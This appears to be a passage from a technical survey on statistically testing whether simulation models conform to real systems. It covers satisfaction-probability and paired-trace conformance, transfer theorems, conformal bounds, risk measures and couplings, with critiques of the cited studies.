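The largest gap is 0.4, between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. With c = 0.2 the verdict would be "does not conform", but five traces from each system are too few to support that verdict. The square root is 1.58, so x is (0.4 − 0.2) × 1.58 = 0.32, and 1 − 2e^(−2x²) is negative, which guarantees no confidence. If the gap were still 0.4 after 100 traces from each system, x would be 1.41 and the confidence 96%. The confidence in a "conforms" verdict is calculated the same way. With 200 traces from each system and a gap of 0.05, it is about 98%.

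These percentages depend on Wang and colleagues' claim that the sampling error has the same limiting distribution whatever F and G are. This step needs some repair, because the classic two-sample theorem assumes that F and G are equal, as Underwood and Paillusson (2024) point out in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*. A test of approximate agreement cannot make that assumption. The formula is still safe for large samples, because the classic limit, taken for a mixture of the two distributions, equals the true limit plus independent Gaussian noise proportional to F − G, and this noise can only make large errors more likely.

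*Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) proves that for equal distributions and equal sample sizes, the error bound 2e^(−2x²) holds without approximation once there are 458 traces a side. For distributions that may differ, Underwood and Paillusson derived a looser bound that holds at any sample size. In the example with 100 traces a side, it lowers the guaranteed confidence from 96% to about 85%. They suspect that a tighter bound exists. *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals* (Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez, 2019) studies how the observed gap behaves in large samples when the distributions differ. Its results could lead to a sharper test, because Wang and colleagues' formula allows for sampling error at every t, even where the curves are close together.

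### Why a failure to find a difference is not enough

The classic Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the same statistic δ, but to check whether the two distributions are exactly equal. It rejects equality if δ is too large for chance to explain. For the ten carts in the table, two equal distributions would produce a δ of 0.4 or more 87% of the time, so the test does not reject equality. An engineer who took this result as evidence that the distributions agree would accept the simulator after ten runs, even though three times as many simulated carts as real ones had stopped by one deadline.

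*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives two reasons why such a test cannot establish agreement. The test may fail to reject only because there were too few data. And since no model is exactly right, a large enough sample will always lead to rejection. Suppose the true gap for the cart were 0.03, which is harmless if c is 0.2. With 10,000 traces from each system and an observed gap of that size, the classic test would reject equality decisively, while the test with a tolerance would accept the simulator with near certainty.

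The mistake is still common in practice. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares 20 simulated and 20 real scores in each of ten experimental cells. It counts a cell as consistent with reality if a 95% interval for the difference between the two averages includes zero. If each score were a success or a failure, success rates of 50% in simulation and 70% in reality would give an interval from roughly −0.50 to +0.10, and the simulator would pass. With the same rates and 200 runs of each system, the interval would exclude zero and the simulator would fail, so a simulator that differs from reality is more likely to pass when testers collect less data.

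Pharmacologists developed equivalence tests to check whether cheap new drugs work about as well as established ones. These tests reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the two distributions differ by at least a set margin, which only strong evidence can overturn. With too little data, they therefore do not conclude that the distributions agree. Wang and colleagues' test also attaches a confidence to both verdicts and keeps sampling until one has enough support.

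Liu and Gandy compare whole distributions of vectors, so their tests do not need a monotone parameter. In their experiments, the version of the test based on a large-sample approximation could accept distributions as equivalent too often when the margin or the sample was small. A version based on resampling the data controlled this error but was less able to detect real equivalence.

### Engine, steering and solar-array models

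Wang and colleagues tested their method on three applications at confidence levels of 95% and 99% and tolerances c of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. Every comparison was between two simulated models, and none involved a physical engine, car or solar array.

| Models compared | Requirement, for every value of its parameter | Largest gap δ | Samples used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota powertrain, detailed and simplified | Air-to-fuel error below 5% at some moment from 0.22 seconds to τ | 1.00 | 8 to 39 | Fails at every c |
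| Lane keeping, predictive controller and network with 30 neurons per layer | Sideways deviation below γ at some moment up to τ | 0.98 to 1.00 | 8 to 43 | Fails at every c |
| Lane keeping, predictive controller and network with 45 neurons per layer | The same | 0.35 to 0.42 | 73 to 10,000 | Passes at 0.40, fails at 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 |
| Solar array, detailed and averaged | Voltage deviation always below γ from 0.5 to 2 seconds | 0.94 to 1.00 | 8 to 39 | Fails at every c |

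The powertrain models come from a series that Toyota researchers proposed as challenge problems for verification methods. According to *Statistical Verification of the Toyota Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, the models become steadily more sophisticated and closer to real designs, and the task in each is to regulate the air-to-fuel ratio. Wang and colleagues set the engine speed to 1,600 revolutions per minute, with random noise of standard deviation 18. The detailed model usually took longer than the simplified one to reach the desired ratio, although the simplified model's creators had presented it as representative of the detailed model.

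The solar models describe a 100-kilowatt array connected to the power grid. In each run, the sunlight weakened from 1,000 watts per square metre to a random minimum near 650 and then recovered, while the temperature changed. The largest voltage deviations in the two models had almost entirely different distributions, although engineers commonly regard the averaged model as a good approximation.

In the lane-keeping study, a predictive controller chose the steering angle by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. This takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the controller's decisions with less. The simulated car drove at 15 metres per second. It started at a random position up to a metre to either side of the lane's centre, and its direction, sideways speed and other starting conditions were also random. The researchers compared how soon each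 controller brought the car close to the centre line.

They concluded that a sufficiently large network can replace the predictive controller. Their results support this only if a very loose tolerance is acceptable. A gap of 0.36 means that, by some deadline, one controller's success rate is 36 percentage points higher than the other's. If the predictive controller succeeds by a given deadline with probability 0.95, conformance at c = 0.40 guarantees only that the network succeeds by then with probability above 0.55. Making the network larger did not help. In a comparison of all four sizes, the final gap was 0.31 for 45 and for 60 neurons per layer, and 0.35 for 300.

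The network with 45 neurons per layer also shows how the number of samples required depends on the distance between δ and c. At 99% confidence, the test needed about 10,000 samples to pass the network at c = 0.40, which is close to the observed gap, but only about 130 to fail it at c = 0.05.

Wang and colleagues describe the lane-keeping requirement as one about settling time, but its formula uses "eventually", so the car only has to come close to the centre line once. A car that swerves across the line satisfies the requirement. The requirement "from time τ onwards, the deviation always stays below γ" would exclude this behaviour and is also monotone in τ.

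A gap near 1 does not show how large a difference is in seconds or volts. If every simulated cart came to rest after 4.00 seconds and every real one after 4.01, δ would be 1, and the simulator would fail at every c below 1. The results for the powertrain and the solar array therefore show that the models differ consistently, but the raw values are needed to judge whether they differ by enough to matter.

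### Matching probabilities and different behaviour

Qin and colleagues object that two systems can conform in this sense, even for a small c, while behaving completely differently and producing individual traces that are far apart. Traces can be far apart by chance even when the simulator is perfect, so that distance is not a flaw in the definition. The objection about behaviour is more serious, because Φ may not cover the respect in which the model is wrong.

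Wang and colleagues accept that two conforming models may behave very differently outside the specifications of interest, and they regard this as part of the purpose of conformance. This fits a long-standing view in simulation research. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, holds that a model is valid only for a purpose, so engineers must establish its validity separately for each question they want it to answer. A model can also be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Sargent adds that engineers should specify the required accuracy before they build the model or very early in the process. For a conformance test, this means choosing Φ and c before seeing any results.

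In the crude simulator described earlier, the cart stops before the barrier exactly as often as the real one, but the two differ on the family of requirements "stops at least d metres short, for every d". At d = 6.8, the simulated cart meets the requirement with probability 0.9 and the real cart with probability 0.05, a gap of 0.85. Replacing one requirement with a monotone family thus removes many of the accidental matches that Qin and colleagues worry about.

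This comparison can miss a subtler fault. Suppose a simulator has the right distribution of μ, but a programming error lets the cart roll freely over the first half of its stopping distance and then slows it twice as hard as the real floor would. The simulated cart still stops in the right places, so the gap is 0 for every d, and the simulator is safe to use for predicting where the cart stops. But the real cart never slows at more than 2.6 metres per second squared, while the simulated one does so in 65% of runs. If the load topples above that limit, the simulator predicts accidents that never happen. The simulated cart also stops in three quarters of the time the real one needs. The family "at rest within t seconds" would reveal this fault, because after 1.5 seconds 30% of the simulated carts are at rest and none of the real ones are.

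Each of these faults is detectable once someone has thought of the right requirement. The reply to Qin and colleagues is therefore convincing when the uses of a model are few and known in advance, but weaker for a simulator that many people will use for purposes they have not yet chosen. Abbas and colleagues compare whole traces because much of a complex machine's behaviour is never specified, and that reason applies here too. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* covers both needs by comparing success rates and measuring how far simulated and real trajectories diverge.

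Checking every important requirement separately can still miss a difference between the two systems, because they can agree on each of two requirements but not on both together. Suppose that, both in the simulator and on the real floor, the cart hits the barrier in 10% of runs and loses its load in 10%. In the simulator these are the same runs, so the cart meets both requirements in 90% of runs. On the real floor they are different runs, so it meets both in only 80%. The difference in probability is 0 for each requirement alone and 0.1 for the two together, so an engineer who needs both at once must add "stops in time and keeps its load" to Φ as a separate requirement.

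## Bounding the distance between paired traces

Paired-trace conformance compares the traces themselves, so it is not limited to the requirements in Φ, as satisfaction-probability conformance is. If the traces are close enough, the model and the system must nearly agree on every requirement, including any written later.

Qin and colleagues call a model and a system (ε, δ)-conformant if a model trace Y₁ and a system trace Y₂, produced under the same input, satisfy

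P( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is a distance between traces, ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted failure probability. If the simulated and real carts are (0.4, 0.05)-conformant in the pointwise distance, they stay within 40 centimetres of each other throughout the run in at least 95% of pairs. The input can include the starting position or an uncertain mass, and it can be random as long as its distribution is known. Conformance depends on how the traces are paired, and even two identical systems can fail to conform if their random outcomes are independent.

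Statisticians often compare distributions with a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Qin and colleagues reject this approach because a divergence can fail to reflect how far apart the traces are. Suppose the simulated cart always stops 2.00 metres from the barrier and the real cart always stops at 2.01 metres. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because neither cart ever produces the other's trace, yet the carts are never more than about a centimetre apart.

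### The transfer theorem

Let C be a function that gives each trace a score, with higher scores being better. Robustness is the main example. The theorem requires that traces close to each other have similar scores. More precisely, there must be positive constants H and γ such that any two traces satisfy

|C(y₁) − C(y₂)| ≤ H · d(y₁, y₂)^γ

This condition is called Hölder continuity. In all of Qin and colleagues' examples, γ is 1, so the scores differ by at most H times the distance.

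The theorem combines this condition with conformance. If the model scores at least c with probability at least 1 − δ̄, and the model and system are (ε, δ)-conformant, then the system scores at least c − Hε^γ with probability at least 1 − δ − δ̄. The proof has four steps:

1. Two things can go wrong in a pair. The model trace can score below c, which has probability at most δ̄, or the two traces can be more than ε apart, which has probability at most δ.
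2. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most δ + δ̄. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the two events are independent.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ̄, therefore, neither happens, so C(Y₁) ≥ c and d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε.
4. In that case, the continuity condition gives C(Y₂) ≥ C(Y₁) − H · d(Y₁, Y₂)^γ ≥ c − Hε^γ.

Suppose the simulated cart meets a requirement with a robustness of at least 1 metre in 95% of runs, and that H and γ are both 1. If the simulated and real carts are (0.4, 0.05)-conformant, the real cart has a robustness of at least 0.6 metres in at least 90% of runs, so it meets the requirement in those runs. If ε were 1.2 metres instead of 0.4, the guaranteed robustness would be −0.2 metres, and the theorem would not rule out the real cart failing in every run. The theorem is useful only if the simulated cart's robustness is larger than Hε^γ.

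One value of δ covers every requirement, because whether the traces in a pair are close doesn't depend on the requirement. The guarantee therefore also covers combinations such as "stops in time and keeps its load", and requirements that engineers think of only after the test.

However, estimating the distance requires traces of the real system. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, proved an earlier transfer result and acknowledged that one could use the same traces to measure the system's risk directly. For a single requirement known in advance, direct measurement is usually better because it avoids both the margin ε and the extra failure probability. Transfer is more attractive when there are many requirements, since checking stored real traces against each new requirement would add another chance of error.

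### Why robustness meets the continuity condition

For the pointwise distance, robustness meets the condition with H = γ = 1. If two traces never differ by more than r, their robustness for any STL requirement differs by at most r. Qin and colleagues prove this by starting from the smallest parts of the formula and working outwards. The robustness of a comparison such as x > c changes by exactly as much as x does. The other operators either reverse a sign, which leaves the size of a difference unchanged, or take the smallest or largest of several values, which changes by at most r if none of the values changes by more than r.

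The simulated run has a robustness of 1 for the requirement to come within 3 metres of the barrier without touching it. The high-grip run is at a pointwise distance of 3 from the simulated run, and its robustness is lower by that full distance, at −2. The late run is further away, at 3.5, but its robustness is still 1.

The value of H depends on the distance. For the Skorokhod metric, which tolerates small shifts in time, Qin and colleagues obtain H = 1 + K, where K is the fastest rate at which a trace can change. The cart starts at 4 metres per second, so H is 5, and a Skorokhod distance of 0.1 allows robustness to change by up to half a metre. Some distances have no valid H for unrestricted continuous traces. For example, if the distance is based on the area between two traces, a very short spike across the barrier line adds very little to it but changes the verdict.

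### Estimating the distance from sampled pairs

Qin and colleagues estimate ε with conformal prediction:

1. Collect k independent pairs of traces and compute the distance within each pair.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the distance in position p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If p is k + 1, there are too few pairs and the bound is infinite.

The method works because a new pair's distance is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking. For any distribution of distances, the new distance is therefore no larger than the p-th distance with probability at least p/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 pairs, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest distance.

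According to Qin and colleagues, the two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if this p-th distance is at most ε. This is too strong, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of pairs that the engineer might have collected. Let q be the distance that exactly 95% of all pairs stay within. All 19 distances fall below q with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. In those tests, the largest distance is also below q, so the engineer gets a bound that covers fewer than 95% of future pairs. Other tests give bounds that cover more than 95%, which brings the average up to 95%.

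A bound's coverage is the share of future pairs that fall within it. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe how coverage varies from one set of pairs to another, following a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 − l and l, where l is (k + 1)δ rounded down. The variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points for 19 pairs and about 0.7 for 1,000. Coverage therefore varies most when data are scarce. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, note that scarce data are common in aircraft design, where engineers want separate error bounds for each region of an aircraft but have few data for some regions. They propose a guarantee for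 the single bound that has been computed, instead of for the average across bounds.

To be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 95% of future pairs, an engineer needs 59 pairs and must use the largest of their distances as the bound. Fifty-nine pairs are enough because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The standard rule would choose the 57th smallest distance, which covers less than 95% of future pairs in about 43% of tests.

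If ε is fixed in advance, the holdout method is simpler. The engineer collects new pairs, counts as failures those whose traces are more than ε apart, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability from the binomial distribution. With 59 pairs and no failures, the limit is 5% at 95% confidence. Dietrich and colleagues show that this limit is tighter than the one from conformal prediction when the number of failures is not known beforehand.

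Both methods assume that future pairs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so the result may no longer hold if the floor changes after the test. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, address this kind of problem by monitoring the system during deployment and raising an alarm when its behaviour no longer fits the model.

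### Limiting the worst distances

(ε, δ)-conformance places no limit on how far apart the traces are in the remaining pairs. If δ is 0.05 and the real cart overshoots the simulated one in 4% of runs, it makes no difference whether it does so by 1 metre or by 100. Qin and colleagues therefore add a second definition that limits the risk of a large distance. It uses a risk measure R, which summarises the bad end of a distribution of costs in one number. They consider two such measures:

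- The value-at-risk at level β (VaR) is the smallest value that the cost stays within with probability at least β.
- The conditional value-at-risk at level β (CVaR) is, for a continuous distribution, the average cost in the worst 1 − β of cases.

(ε, δ)-conformance holds exactly when the VaR of the distance at level 1 − δ is at most ε. CVaR also depends on how bad the worst cases are. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) illustrates the difference with two options, each with three possible outcomes of probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 for the first option and 1, 1.99 and 10 billion for the second. At the 70% level, the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second; one that minimised CVaR would choose the first.

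Risk can also transfer from a model to a system. If the cost of a trace is its negative score, −C, and γ is 1, then in every pair the system's cost is at most the model's cost plus H times the distance. Qin and colleagues derive

R(−C(Y₂)) ≤ R(−C(Y₁)) + H · R(d(Y₁, Y₂))

The derivation requires three properties of R. If one cost is never lower than another, its risk must not be lower either. Multiplying a cost by a positive constant must multiply its risk by the same constant. R must also be subadditive, meaning that the risk of a sum of costs is at most the sum of their risks.

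The inequality holds for CVaR but can fail for VaR. Qin and colleagues state that both have all three properties and cite Majumdar and Pavone, who list VaR as failing subadditivity. Suppose the simulated cart crosses the barrier's line by 1 metre in 4% of runs and stops 1 metre short in the rest. The real cart does the same, except that it also crosses by 1 metre in a different 4% of runs, ending 2 metres beyond the simulated cart. At the 95% level, the VaR of the simulated cart's cost is −1 and the VaR of the distance is 0, so the inequality would limit the real cart's VaR to −1. But the real cart crosses the line in 8% of runs, so its VaR is 1. For VaR, one can use the first transfer theorem, which adds the two failure probabilities.

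CVaR is harder to estimate because it depends on rare cases. Qin and colleagues give an upper confidence bound that equals the estimate plus a margin of error. For the worst 1% of 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 times the range of possible distances, so the bound gives no information.

### Case studies with simulated vehicles

Qin and colleagues tested their definitions on four examples, using only simulated traces. Each example compared two controllers, or two settings of one controller, on the same vehicle, so none measured the distance between a model and a physical machine.

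The first example was the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle as a moving point. The car followed a prescribed sequence of turns, while one of two controllers set its speed. Its starting position and the disturbances to its motion were random. The car had to pass through 50 target regions in order, one per time step. The table shows the results with 3,000 pairs and δ̄ = 0.05.

| δ | First controller's robustness bound, c | Distance bound, ε | Transferred bound for the second controller, c − ε | Bound measured directly on the second controller |
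|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 | −0.41 | 0.11 |

The second controller met the requirement with high probability, but the transferred bound could not establish this for any δ in the table. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a negative bound does not allow this conclusion. For δ = 0.05, the distance bound would have had to be less than half as large. Direct measurement on traces of the second controller gave a positive bound, and estimating the distance required those traces anyway.

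In another run with only 100 pairs and δ = 0.20, the estimated ε covered 76% of test pairs instead of the intended 80%. The guarantee holds only on average over sets of pairs, so a shortfall of this size is unsurprising.

The other three examples were more complex:

- **F-16 aircraft.** A system for avoiding collisions with the ground had to keep the altitude at or above 1,000 in the model's units. The second version had different controller settings. The starting state and the aircraft's centre of gravity varied at random. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, ε was 200.
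- **Lane keeping in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator.** Two learned controllers steered a car through a 180-degree left turn, and the car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a learned safety function. With 700 pairs, ε was 1.88.
- **Spacecraft rendezvous.** One spacecraft had to approach another within a cone-shaped region and reach a target area. The two controllers used the same methods as those for the Dubins car. With 7,000 pairs, ε was 0.18.

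The next table shows the CVaR inequality for all four examples. The cost is the negative of robustness, so a negative value means the vehicle meets the requirement on average even in its worst cases. The figures cover the worst 5% of cases for the Dubins car and the worst 1% for the other examples.

| Example | CVaR of first controller's cost | CVaR of distance | Transferred bound for the second controller | Second controller's measured CVaR |
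|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Spacecraft | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The measured values satisfy the inequality in all four examples. But every transferred bound is positive, so none of them shows that the second controller is safe in its worst cases. In three of the examples, no valid bound could have shown this, because the measured CVaR is positive. In the fourth, the F-16 example, both versions stay 62.3 above the minimum altitude on average in their worst cases, but the transferred bound allows the second version to fall 138 below it. The pointwise distance for a gap of 200 in altitude is the same whether the aircraft is near the minimum or far above it.

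Qin and colleagues conclude that engineers could use conformance when they change a controller and are willing to accept some loss of safety. Their examples do not yet support this, because the distances between the two versions were larger than the first version's safety margin.

### Inputs with no known distribution

An input may also have no known distribution, for instance because an attacker chooses it. For this case, Qin and colleagues define a stricter kind of conformance, in which the traces must be close for all inputs at once:

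P( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε for every input u ) ≥ 1 − δ

The transfer theorem still holds if one replaces each system's score with its lowest score over all inputs. The difficulty is estimating ε. Qin and colleagues place a grid over the possible inputs and calculate a conformal bound at each point. They take the largest of these bounds, Z, and add a correction Lκ for the inputs between grid points. Here κ is the greatest distance from any input to the nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the distance between the traces can change with the input. They claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the traces stay within Z + Lκ of each other for every input.

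The proof shows that this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each input separately. It then concludes that the bound holds for all inputs together with the same probability, which does not follow. Suppose the cart has 25 brake settings, each with its own valve, and manufacturing errors in the valves are independent. The grid can include every setting, so no correction is needed. If 95% of carts match the simulator at any given setting, the share that match at all 25 is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The August 2023 preprint and the version published at a conference later that year both contain this step.

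The part of the proof that holds is still useful because it covers an attacker who must choose the brake setting without knowing which valves are faulty, but not one who has inspected the cart and can choose its worst setting.

The union bound repairs the proof. With 25 grid points and a total failure probability of 0.05, the failure probability at each point can be at most 0.05/25 = 0.002. The conformal estimate needs at least 499 pairs at each point to achieve this, or 12,475 in all. This is feasible for a simulator, but the number of pairs rises quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs with ten grid values each give 10,000 grid points and require about 2 billion pairs.

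The method for estimating an unknown L has a similar gap. Qin and colleagues sample pairs of inputs, calculate how fast the distance between the traces changes from one input to the other, and take a conformal bound on these rates. This bounds the rate for another randomly chosen pair of inputs, but L must be at least the highest possible rate. If both inputs in a pair are tested under the same random outcome, no sampled rate can exceed L, so the estimate will usually be too low.

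An experiment on the Dubins car applied the whole procedure, dividing the starting positions into 25 cells and sampling 650 trajectories in each. The largest conformal bound was 0.756 and the correction was 0.069, for a total of 0.825. On new test sets of 1,000 and 2,500 starting positions, at least 99.96% of the distances were within this total, compared with a target of 90%. But the test drew starting positions at random and did not look for the worst position under each random outcome, so it did not check the claim about all inputs together. The 650 trajectories per cell were enough to apply the union bound at δ = 0.05, using the largest distance in each cell.

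*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* also seeks a guarantee for all states and inputs, using a gap function. This approach also depends on a limit on how fast the gap can change, but the gap function applies to the average result of a single step rather than to the distance between whole traces, as paired-trace conformance does.

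## How runs of the model and the system are paired

Whether a model passes a paired-trace conformance test depends on how the tester pairs its traces with the system's. Suppose the system's trace is a single number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a perfect model has the same distribution. If the tester draws the two numbers independently, they lie within ε of each other with probability 2ε − ε², which is 0.19 for ε = 0.1, so the perfect model fails at this tolerance unless δ is at least 0.81. If the tester instead matches the numbers by rank, median with median and so on, the distance is always zero. If the tester matches each number with the one half a unit away, no pair is within 0.1.

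The cart behaves the same way. Suppose μ is uniformly distributed between 0.06 and 0.26 both in the simulator and on the real floor. Two carts with the same μ produce the same trace, but if their μ values are drawn independently, they stay within half a metre of each other in only about 16% of pairs.

### Couplings

A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs of traces that leaves the distributions of the model and the system unchanged. Independent draws, matching by rank (which *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) calls quantile coupling) and the half-unit shift are couplings of the two uniform numbers. Pairing every system trace with the model's median is not a coupling, because the model does not always produce its median.

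The transfer theorem holds under any coupling, because its proof adds two failure probabilities, which is valid for every joint distribution. The theorem's premise about the score concerns only the model's distribution, and its conclusion concerns only the system's. A pass under one coupling is therefore enough to support transfer, even if nobody could produce the coupling's pairs in a laboratory. A failure under independent draws is weak evidence against the model, since even a perfect model can fail.

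Engineers can also chain couplings. If they have coupled a simple model with a detailed simulator, and the simulator with the machine, they can join the two couplings through the simulator's trace. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) shows for single steps that the joined coupling's failure probability is at most the sum of the two, and the same holds for whole traces. If the simple model stays within 0.2 metres of the simulator in 97% of pairs, and the simulator stays within 0.3 metres of the real cart in 98%, the joined coupling keeps the simple model within 0.5 metres of the real cart in at least 95%.

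HyperPSTL draws runs independently, which suits the engine example of Wang and colleagues because two engines from a production line have unrelated parameters. In a conformance test, however, the distance between independently drawn runs includes both the model's error and the system's own variation. Qin and colleagues pair runs inconsistently. In their definition, one random outcome determines both traces, but their theorem for estimating ε uses independent pairs, and the pairs they plot share a starting condition. Their bounds can still be used for transfer, which works with any coupling, but some of the distance they measured may be variation that two runs of the same system would also show.

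### Strassen's theorem

Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, found how close the best coupling can bring two distributions. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) gives the theorem in a form with separate tolerances for distance and probability, which is what conformance needs. For a set A of traces, let A^ε be the set of all traces within ε of A. These two statements are then equivalent:

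- Some coupling satisfies P( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- For every measurable set A, P(Y₁ ∈ A) ≤ P(Y₂ ∈ A^ε) + δ.

The theorem applies to any complete and separable metric space, which includes traces made of finitely many real-valued readings under the pointwise distance.

A coupling in which at most a share δ of pairs are more than ε apart implies the inequality, because if a model trace lies in A and its partner is within ε, the partner lies in A^ε. The converse is harder to show, but a finite version makes it plausible. Suppose there are 100 traces from each side, δ is 0.05, and only traces at most ε apart can be matched. A matching that leaves at most five traces on each side without a partner then exists exactly when, for every group of k model traces, at least k − 5 system traces are within ε of some trace in the group.

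If A contains the traces that meet some requirement, A^ε contains those that meet it with an allowance of ε. By the theorem, a good coupling exists exactly when every requirement transfers from the model to the system, meaning that the system's probability of meeting the loosened requirement is at most δ lower than the model's probability of meeting the original. Using the best coupling also removes the self-conformance failure. The exact simulator whose cart stops at 2 or 6 metres matched the real cart in only half of independent pairs, but matches it in every pair under the best coupling.

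The Lévy–Prokhorov distance between two distributions is the smallest ε for which the inequality holds with δ = ε. Under the best coupling, two systems are (ε, ε)-conformant exactly when this distance is at most ε. The distance uses one number as both a length and a probability, so it depends on the unit of length. If a simulated cart always stops 10 centimetres from where the real one does, the distance is 0.1 when measured in metres but 1, its maximum, when measured in centimetres. Keeping ε and δ separate is therefore better for engineering purposes.

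### Total variation and Wasserstein distances

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. It connects the two definitions of conformance. If Φ contains every measurable requirement, satisfaction-probability conformance within c bounds the total variation distance by c. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also express it as the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two traces differ. It is thus the smallest δ for which some coupling achieves conformance with ε = 0.

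Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, describe the same distance, total variation (TV), as a guessing game. A fair coin toss determines which system produces a trace, and an observer who sees only the trace guesses which one it was. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½TV. When TV is 0.05, that probability is 52.5%, barely better than chance. But TV doesn't measure how far apart traces are. If one cart always stops at 2.00 metres and another always stops at 2.01, their TV is 1, although their Lévy–Prokhorov distance in metres is only 0.01.

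The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired traces over all couplings. To compare it with the others, suppose μ is uniformly distributed between 0.06 and 0.26 in the simulator and between 0.07 and 0.27 on the real floor. The table shows the pointwise distance between the carts under three couplings. "By rank" pairs each simulated μ with a real one that is 0.01 higher. "Identical where possible" uses the same μ for both carts in 95% of pairs, and in the rest it pairs the simulator's most slippery floors with the least slippery real floors.

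| Coupling | Average distance | Distance that 95% of pairs stay within | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6 m | 7.1 m | 10.4 m |
| By rank | 0.47 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m |
| Identical where possible | 0.47 m | 0 m | 10.3 m |

All three rows describe the same simulator and the same cart, and each gives a valid guarantee. An engineer who accepts a failure probability of 5% should use identical pairs, which transfer every requirement with no loss of margin. An engineer who needs a bound for every run should match runs by rank. These two couplings both attain the Wasserstein distance of 0.47 metres, so that distance does not distinguish many small errors from a few very large ones.

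A small Wasserstein distance keeps average robustness close, because the robustness of two traces differs by no more than their pointwise distance. The average robustness of the two carts therefore differs by at most 0.47 metres for any STL requirement. The Wasserstein distance also limits the probability that paired traces are far apart, but less tightly. Gibbs and Su prove that the square of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance is at most the Wasserstein distance, so a Wasserstein distance of 1 centimetre guarantees that some coupling keeps the traces within 10 centimetres in 90% of pairs. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance gives no such bound on the Wasserstein distance if traces can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose a simulator is exact except in one run out of n, when its cart ends n metres from the right place. As n grows, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance falls to zero, but the Wasserstein distance stays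 at 1 metre.

### The case against divergences

Qin and colleagues support their case against distances between distributions with a two-part proposition. One part, like the example of the carts that stop a centimetre apart, concerns two systems with constant outputs, 0 and ε. Constant outputs have only one coupling, so the choice of coupling makes no difference. The argument is sound against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the same example works against total variation. It does not work against the Wasserstein distance, which Qin and colleagues also call unsuitable, or against the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, because both equal ε when ε is small.

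The other part concerns two systems with the same uniform distribution on [0, a]. Every divergence between them is zero, but the probability that their outputs lie within ε of each other is 2ε/a − ε²/a², which approaches zero as a grows. This formula assumes independent draws, which the definition of conformance does not require. Identical distributions always have a coupling with distance zero, so the counterexample fails under the best coupling and is an argument only against independent pairing.

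Qin and colleagues' worry is justified for some uses of a model. An operator might run a simulator alongside a cart to predict where that cart will stop on today's floor. A simulator that had the right distribution but drew its own μ independently would be of little help, and no distance between distributions would reveal the problem. For this use, the test must use the pairs of runs that will occur in operation, whereas for requirements on single traces only the distributions matter.

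### Coupling one step at a time

Computer scientists often compare probabilistic models state by state instead of trace by trace. A probabilistic bisimulation relates states that have the same observable labels and the same probability of moving into each class of related states. According to *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), the idea of extending a relation from states to distributions came from research on these bisimulations. Since any error in a probability breaks an exact bisimulation, approximate versions allow a tolerance. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026), a coupling of the two next states must keep them related with probability at least 1 − ϱ.

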